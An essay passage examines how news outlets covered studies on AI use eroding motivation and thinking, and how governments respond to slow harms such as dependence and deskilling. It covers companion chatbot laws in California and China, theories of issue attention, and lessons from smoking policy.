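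Headlines didn't always reflect Liu's caution. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 headlined its article *Suntem „broasca fiartă” a tehnologiei* ("We are technology's 'boiled frog'") and promised to show how AI blunts our intelligence. It added that the effects appear in only 10 minutes, although the boiled frog is a metaphor for gradual harm. The article itself quoted Liu saying that AI doesn't simply make people less intelligent. Another Romanian site, HotNews.ro, used the same Independent story but told readers that later work had disproved the old belief about frogs.

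The Spanish site OKDIARIO exaggerated the findings in the other direction, claiming in its headline that neuroscience suggests continued use of AI will have serious long-term consequences for memory and learning. The experiments involved no neuroscience, memory tests or continued use of AI. The article below the headline described them accurately and noted that the paper hadn't been peer-reviewed.

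By October 2026 the paper had been peer reviewed, and Liu and colleagues had presented it at a conference in San Francisco. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation* (2026) still led with the ten-minute figure. Its first paragraph was more precise than most of the April coverage because it referred to simple problems, similar tasks and people who want quick answers. Peer review had made the paper more credible, but its findings still came from short experiments.

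These few articles can't show how the press in general covered the study. Depending on the article, a reader could have seen the same 15 minutes described as a slow decline, a sudden injury or a reason to ask for hints.

### Whose problem it becomes

Some of the coverage differed from the paper on the cause and the remedy, two of Entman's four parts of a frame. Liu and colleagues blame design. They argue that a good teacher sometimes refuses to help, whereas companies build AI assistants to give complete answers immediately. They call tutoring modes and limits on use "band-aids" and want developers to aim for what people can do without AI as well as with it.

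Digital Trends told readers they should probably rethink how they use AI. OKDIARIO recommended trying a problem with pen and paper first and asking the chatbot for explanations. This advice is sensible and easy to follow, but it turns a complaint about a product into a matter of self-discipline, much as the clerk's employer might buy software that writes her letters and then blame her for getting lazy.

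Not every outlet did this. The Decoder reported the researchers' view that advice to users is inadequate, and Harrison Dupré ended with their appeal to the industry. Liu told the Independent that people should design and use the tools carefully.

### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

A smaller study had received the same kind of coverage a year earlier. In June 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and her colleagues posted *Your Brain on ChatGPT* online before peer review. They had divided 54 people from the Boston area into three groups. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with Google's search engine and one with no help. Each participant wore an EEG headset, which recorded the brain's electrical activity.

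The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, the coordination of activity between different parts of the brain. Most of its members couldn't correctly quote from an essay they had just handed in. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. The nine who had been using ChatGPT now wrote without it, and their connectivity was weaker than that of people who had practised unaided. Kosmyna and her colleagues called the suspected long-term harm "cognitive debt".

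A person who lets ChatGPT write her essay unsurprisingly has less to think about while it writes. A lasting effect would be more alarming, but the evidence for it came from a single session in which two groups of nine people swapped conditions.

TIME's Chow opened by asking whether ChatGPT harms critical thinking and answered that the study had "returned some concerning results". Headlines elsewhere were firmer. TechNewsWorld's *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time* (2025) and Mad in America's *ChatGPT weakens your ability to think, MIT study finds* (2025) both presented damage to thinking as the finding, although Mad in America noted that the study had not yet been peer reviewed.

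On the project's website, Kosmyna's team answered "No!" to the question of whether it was safe to say that chatbots were making people dumber, and asked journalists to avoid words such as "stupid", "brain rot", "harm" and "damage". Reporters who wrote in the first few days may not have seen this. But the paper's title echoes a famous American anti-drugs advertisement that showed an egg frying in a pan, so headlines about damaged brains were always likely.

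Kosmyna also wanted the attention. She told Chow that she published without waiting for peer review because she feared that within months some policymaker would decide on a "GPT kindergarten". Publishing early is a reasonable response to Collingridge's problem, that proof of harm tends to come after society has adjusted to a technology. But it also meant that the public heard the conclusion before other scientists had checked it.

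Later assessments of the study were mostly unfavourable. The education researchers Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone pointed out that the unaided group had already written without help three times before the fourth session, whereas the former ChatGPT users were doing so for the first time. Lack of practice could explain much of the difference, as it could in Liu and colleagues' experiments. In January 2026, Milos Stankovic and colleagues published a longer comment in which they criticised the sample size, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in the results, and questioned whether others could reproduce them.

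Some critics were quicker. Peter Attia, a doctor who writes about health and longevity, complained about the headlines within about a week and said "alarm spreads faster than truth". But fewer people probably read a correction than the original story, and the study stayed in the news. Nearly a year later, Cramer cited it as earlier evidence linking AI to "cognitive decline" without mentioning the criticism.

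### Counting the stories

To measure how much attention the press gives to slow harm, researchers need a *content analysis* rather than a few memorable headlines. In a content analysis, they collect a large number of articles and classify them by fixed rules. Two analyses published in 2025 come closest to measuring this attention.

For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund collected 5,846 articles from popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used software to sort more than 49,000 sentences by the kind of situation described, such as creating something or being in danger, and read part of the material themselves. Coverage of AI rose tenfold after the release, and writers associated AI more closely with danger. The period ends in mid-2023, when few people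 had used a chatbot long enough to depend on it.

Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos categorized the harms reported by news outlets in a broader sample, from 27 countries, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks and then by unsafe content. Cognitive risks came fourth, ahead of existential and environmental ones. The emphasis on each category varied with the outlet's politics.

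The fourth place suggests that worries about people's minds were already getting more coverage than extinction. But the category doesn't measure gradual dependence alone, because a cognitive harm can happen in one evening, when a chatbot convinces a man of something false, or over five years, as a clerk forgets how to write. The agency's inability to keep its promises to tenants without AI might count as a societal risk or not appear at all. Neither study counts slow dependence separately, so nobody can yet say whether the press neglects it.

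A study of how the news reports gradual dependence on AI would have to record how quickly each harm develops, as well as what the article is about. Two people working independently could note whether the harm in each article was sudden or gradual, what prompted the story, whom the writer blamed and what remedy was proposed. The researchers would then check how often the two coders agreed, because "gradual" is a matter of judgement. They would also need to decide how to count republished stories. The Independent's story about the frog reached readers in Malaysia, Romania and Israel, and counting every version would make one reporter's choice look like a worldwide trend.

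It would also be useful to record the period the evidence covers and the period the article makes claims about. Liu and colleagues' study covered about a quarter of an hour, while the coverage made claims about periods ranging from ten minutes to a lifetime of schooling. Comparing these periods across many articles would show whether reporters usually draw long-term warnings from short studies or whether the coverage of this study was unusual.

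The hardest part of studying this coverage would be choosing which articles to include. A search for "dependence" or "deskilling" finds only stories whose writers already see a problem. Suppose a local business reporter writes that, thanks to AI, a letting agency now answers every tenant within the hour with half as many clerks. That article describes gradual dependence quite precisely but presents it as good news, so the search would miss it.

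## Whether governments act on slow harms before something dramatic happens

Government statisticians, inspectors and expert committees could find a slow harm such as dependence on AI before reporters do, but governments may not act on what they find. Polls show broad support for regulating AI, but ministers can't tell from this whether to start with deepfakes, job losses or clerks losing the ability to write letters.

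### Three accounts of political attention

The economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued in *Up and down with ecology* that most domestic problems suddenly become prominent, stay so for a short time and then fade from public view, although they remain largely unsolved. He called this the *issue-attention cycle*.

At first, few people outside the affected group care about a problem. Then something alarms the public, and people feel confident that the government can solve it. Simonpoli (2023) gives the murder of George Floyd and a photograph of a drowned child as recent examples of such shocks. Next, people realise what a solution would require, including what they would have to give up themselves. Their interest declines, and the problem then gets only occasional attention.

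Downs thought this was most likely when a problem hurts a minority and comes from arrangements that benefit many other people. Dependence on AI fits the second condition well. The letting agency's tenants like getting a reply within the hour, so a law that slowed replies would be unpopular before it helped anyone.

Hogwood and B. Guy Peters (1985) tested Downs's idea against changes in American government organisations. Government activity on an issue usually peaked when public concern was highest or just afterwards. This fits Downs's idea but doesn't prove that concern caused the activity, because a president who launches a programme also makes people think about the problem.

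John Kingdon coined the term *focusing event* in 1984 for a crisis, symbol or personal experience that pushes an issue onto the agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed it in 1997. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that harms a particular place or group, or reveals that such harm is possible (definition quoted in full in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). The public and policymakers must also learn about it at almost the same time.

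The word "potential" matters because nobody can tell beforehand how much change an event will bring. The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and the spill ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. School shootings also get enormous attention but seldom change the law. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, stresses that an event gives people who already have a solution a short time to push for it, with no guarantee that they will succeed.

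A clerk's fading skill could never be a focusing event under this definition. But politicians can also learn of slow harms through *indicators*, statistics that show a problem getting worse, and governments can act early on that evidence. When avian influenza spread more widely in the mid-2000s, human cases rose slowly enough for American officials to revise emergency plans and vaccine liability law before any pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues add that such early measures usually prepare for a danger without addressing its causes.

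Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, define a *creeping crisis* as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space. Smaller events give warning of it, but attention comes and goes, and the authorities don't do enough. AIDS, one of their examples, had been killing Americans for years, but the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985.

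One suggested reason governments neglect slow harms is that when officials deal successfully with one symptom, people may stop paying attention while the underlying threat grows. Another is that a society may understand the threat but leave it alone because too many people depend on its cause, such as cheap antibiotics or cars.

The second reason applies to AI almost word for word. But Boin and colleagues' definition of a creeping crisis includes an inadequate response, so a slow threat that governments handled well wouldn't count. Their article is therefore better at explaining how neglect happens than at showing how often it does.

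None of these writers was discussing dependence on AI. The table shows what each account would lead one to expect.

| Account | Expected response to dependence on AI |
|---|---|
| Downs | Laws follow a scandal, and interest fades once people see what real change would cost them |
| Birkland | Laws address the harm that a particular event exposed, if someone has a solution ready |
| Boin and colleagues | Officials deal with visible symptoms while reliance continues to grow |

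### Companion chatbots before the lawsuits

Companion chatbots are the best test so far, because their use grew over several years and governments have now passed laws about them. Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022. In spring 2025 the charity Common Sense Media surveyed American teenagers and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and about half used one at least a few times a month. These figures include ordinary chatbots used for company, and someone who chats a few times a month is hardly dependent. Still, using AI companions had become common among teenagers before any American state had a law about them.

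Italy's data protection authority acted early. In February 2023 it ordered the maker of Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It could move quickly because it was enforcing existing privacy law, though that law isn't designed to deal with emotional dependence.

In the United States the issue became prominent through the courts. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself that February. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of the company's chatbot characters. Other families also sued, including the Raines, who filed a case against OpenAI in August 2025. The following month the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assessed the effects of companion chatbots on children, and bereaved parents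 testified before a Senate subcommittee. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

Birkland's definition fits the lawsuit better than the death, because the family knew about the death in February but the public and politicians learned of it together eight months later. The series of lawsuits also had more effect than the first one alone. DeLeo and colleagues cite research that found the same with disasters, where accumulated experience usually does more than a single event to make new policy possible.

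### What California's law requires

California's law on companion chatbots came after a death. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill, SB 243, in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. Garcia campaigned for it, and the governor signed it that October.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) mainly deals with crises. A company can't offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express thoughts of either. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must say that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

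Only one provision of the Act directly addresses heavy use. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. A teenager could talk to the chatbot for two hours every evening for years and never see the reminder. The words "dependence" and "addiction" don't appear in the Act.

An earlier version of the bill also covered chatbots that give users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encourage them to use the service more, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Legislators dropped this part before they passed the bill. It was the part that dealt with how a product creates a habit, but it would have been hard to enforce, because a chatbot that gives good answers also encourages people to come back.

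This is close to what Boin and colleagues describe. The Act responds to the worst symptom but does little about the reliance that families said preceded it. It will also produce little evidence about that reliance. From July 2027, companies must report how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how long people use the chatbots or how many have tried to stop. Boin and colleagues warn that a creeping crisis may go undetected for a long time if policymakers don't measure it.

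### What China's rules require

China acted without a comparable scandal at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reported in February that no such case had received wide publicity there. A Chinese standards body had already listed "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" as a risk in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials opened draft rules for comment on 27 December 2025 and adopted the final version on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July, about ten months after the standards body's warning.

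According to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, the rules cover services that offer companionship or emotional support by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, lists safety assessments, anti-addiction measures and extra protection for minors and elderly users. Article 19 requires an easy way to leave the service. The December draft had also prohibited companies from designing products to replace people's social lives or make users dependent.

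The Chinese rules address dependence itself, whereas the Californian law mainly covers crises. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, draws this contrast in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) ("Embedding Values and Procedural Defence"). She argues that American law lets users decide how close a relationship with a chatbot should become, and intervenes only in extreme situations such as self-harm. In her account, Chinese regulators treat users as vulnerable and the relationship as something the state should shape.

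Xin clearly prefers her own country's approach, and the wording of a rule doesn't show how well officials will enforce it. There is also a good reason for the American reluctance, since a regulator that can decide which attachments are healthy has great power over private life, and the Chinese rules list national security among their purposes. Someone could worry about emotional dependence and still not want a government to have that power.

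China acted on more than a forecast. The Carnegie Endowment found that people in Chinese policy circles often cited the Character.AI case when they discussed these risks, so some of the alarm came from an American tragedy. Officials also had a similar policy to copy, having limited children in 2021 to about three hours of online gaming in an ordinary week. Birkland and Kingdon would both expect a government to move faster when it already has a solution.

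Neither law would apply to the letting agency's clerk, even if she relied on her AI assistant for thirty years. China exempts services that people use as work assistants, and California exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations and productivity.

### How quickly a sudden harm gets an answer

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Eighteen days later, on 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission announced that automated calls with AI-generated voices were illegal unless the recipient had agreed to receive them. California's law on companion chatbots came almost a year after Garcia's lawsuit and three years after Character.AI's launch.

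The fake calls closely match Birkland's definition. They came suddenly, they affected voters in one state, and officials and the public learned about them at the same time. People who put sudden harms first might say the commission got its priorities right, since the primary was only two days away.

The cases differed in more than suddenness. The commission could use a 1991 law on unwanted calls, and it had started an inquiry into AI and telephone fraud the previous November. Nobody would miss the fake calls, whereas a strict law on companion chatbots would take something from the millions of people who enjoy talking to them. A fairer comparison would use a slow harm that officials could also stop under existing law without annoying anyone. The closest case is the Italian order against Replika, and that regulator also acted quickly.

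### What governments have done about lost skill

Governments have done less about the loss of skill and judgement, and most of what they have done is give advice. The best official summary is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with the support of some 30 governments. It lists risks to human autonomy as "systemic", alongside effects on jobs. It cites early evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a system's output without checking it properly. It also says that AI companions have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of greater loneliness and less contact with other people.

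The international report reviews evidence and doesn't recommend policies, so governments can endorse it without doing anything. Governments that take part can't easily claim later that they had never heard of deskilling, but they have no obligation to prevent it. In China, by contrast, draft rules followed the official warning about AI companions within four months.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. This is a rare example of a law about over-reliance that didn't follow a disaster. But awareness is a modest requirement, because a doctor can know that she tends to trust the software and still have lost the ability to find a growth without it.

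Aviation regulators have gone further. In January 2013 the American aviation authority urged airlines to give pilots more practice at flying by hand because an analysis of flight data had found more errors in manual flying. Van de Sande and colleagues want a similar remedy for endoscopists. But crashes had already made the problem familiar in aviation. In 2009 an Air France jet fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board, after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control.

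Education authorities have been quicker, probably because schools exist to teach skills and already have rules about how pupils may work. Chinese guidelines of May 2025 say that primary school pupils shouldn't use open-ended AI text generators on their own. In January 2026 England's Department for Education added cognitive development to its safety standards for AI products in schools. The standards favour products that offer hints and ask for a pupil's own attempt before giving a full answer. After their experiments with fractions, Liu and colleagues asked developers to do something similar.

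Both authorities acted without waiting for a tragedy. They could do so because their rules cover children in school, where adults already decide when a pupil may use a calculator. Only the clerk's employer has that kind of control over her, and the employer bought the chatbot to save time.

### How statistics changed policy on smoking

A slow harm can change policy without a disaster, as smoking did. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who had other diseases. Only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the others. An American study published the same year also linked smoking to lung cancer.

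Governments were slow to act on the 1950 studies linking smoking to lung cancer. The American Surgeon General, Luther Terry, concluded in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Warnings appeared on American cigarette packets in 1966 and cigarette advertisements disappeared from television and radio in 1971, 16 and 21 years after the studies. England didn't ban smoking in enclosed workplaces and pubs until 2007. Tobacco companies caused some of this delay by paying for research and advertising that cast doubt on the evidence.

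Attention to smoking also did not rise and fall as Downs would expect. The political scientists Rogan Kersh and James Morone consider tobacco a case in which pressure grew until the government took extensive action. A student's summary of their argument, *a linear approach to issue attention* (2013), lists medical evidence, social disapproval, attacks on the industry and a mass movement among the things that can add to this pressure.

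Even in this case, the statistics needed publicity. Terry released his report on a Saturday, partly so that it would appear in the Sunday papers. Governments can plan news events like this to draw attention to a slow harm.

If policy on deskilling by AI took as long after the Polish colonoscopy study of 2025 as cigarette warnings took after 1950, the first warnings would appear in 2041. The evidence on smoking was also much stronger. Doctors record deaths from lung cancer, so researchers could count them and compare smokers with non-smokers over many years. There is no similar official record when a clerk forgets how to write a letter.

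### Whether it is right to wait

Some delay is sensible when the evidence is thin, as it is for deskilling. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023, about five weeks after its release, partly because officials feared it would harm learning. They lifted the block in May, when the head of the school system said they had overlooked the technology's potential out of knee-jerk fear.

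A hasty rule could do more harm in medicine. Suppose a government had read the Polish study and required every endoscopist to work without AI one day a week. In the later Norwegian trial, AI helped inexperienced doctors and no clear decline followed. If that trial is closer to the truth, some patients would have had worse examinations to protect doctors from a danger that was small or temporary.

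Governments face what the *International AI Safety Report* calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt measures that don't work. If they wait for proof, they may be unprepared when the harm arrives. Those who argue against waiting usually cite Collingridge's warning that by the time a harm is obvious, people may have organised their work around the technology. A letting agency that uses a chatbot to answer tenants' letters could stop fairly easily in the first year, while its clerks still know the job. After ten years, a government order to stop would leave those letters unanswered.

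The case for waiting is strongest where a mistake would be easy to undo, and it depends on someone collecting evidence in the meantime. If a government waits five years without measuring anything, it will be having the same argument in 2031, when more people will rely on AI.

Governments already have some of the measurements they need. In 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT was appearing, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested adults in 31 countries on reading, mathematics and problem-solving. The results could serve as a baseline. But the previous round began in 2011, and at that pace the next results would come in the mid-2030s. A smaller test every two years would show a decline much sooner. It wouldn't show whether AI was the cause, because literacy had already stalled or fallen in most of these countries before chatbots became common. To find that out, governments would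 also need to ask people how they use AI and follow the same people over time.
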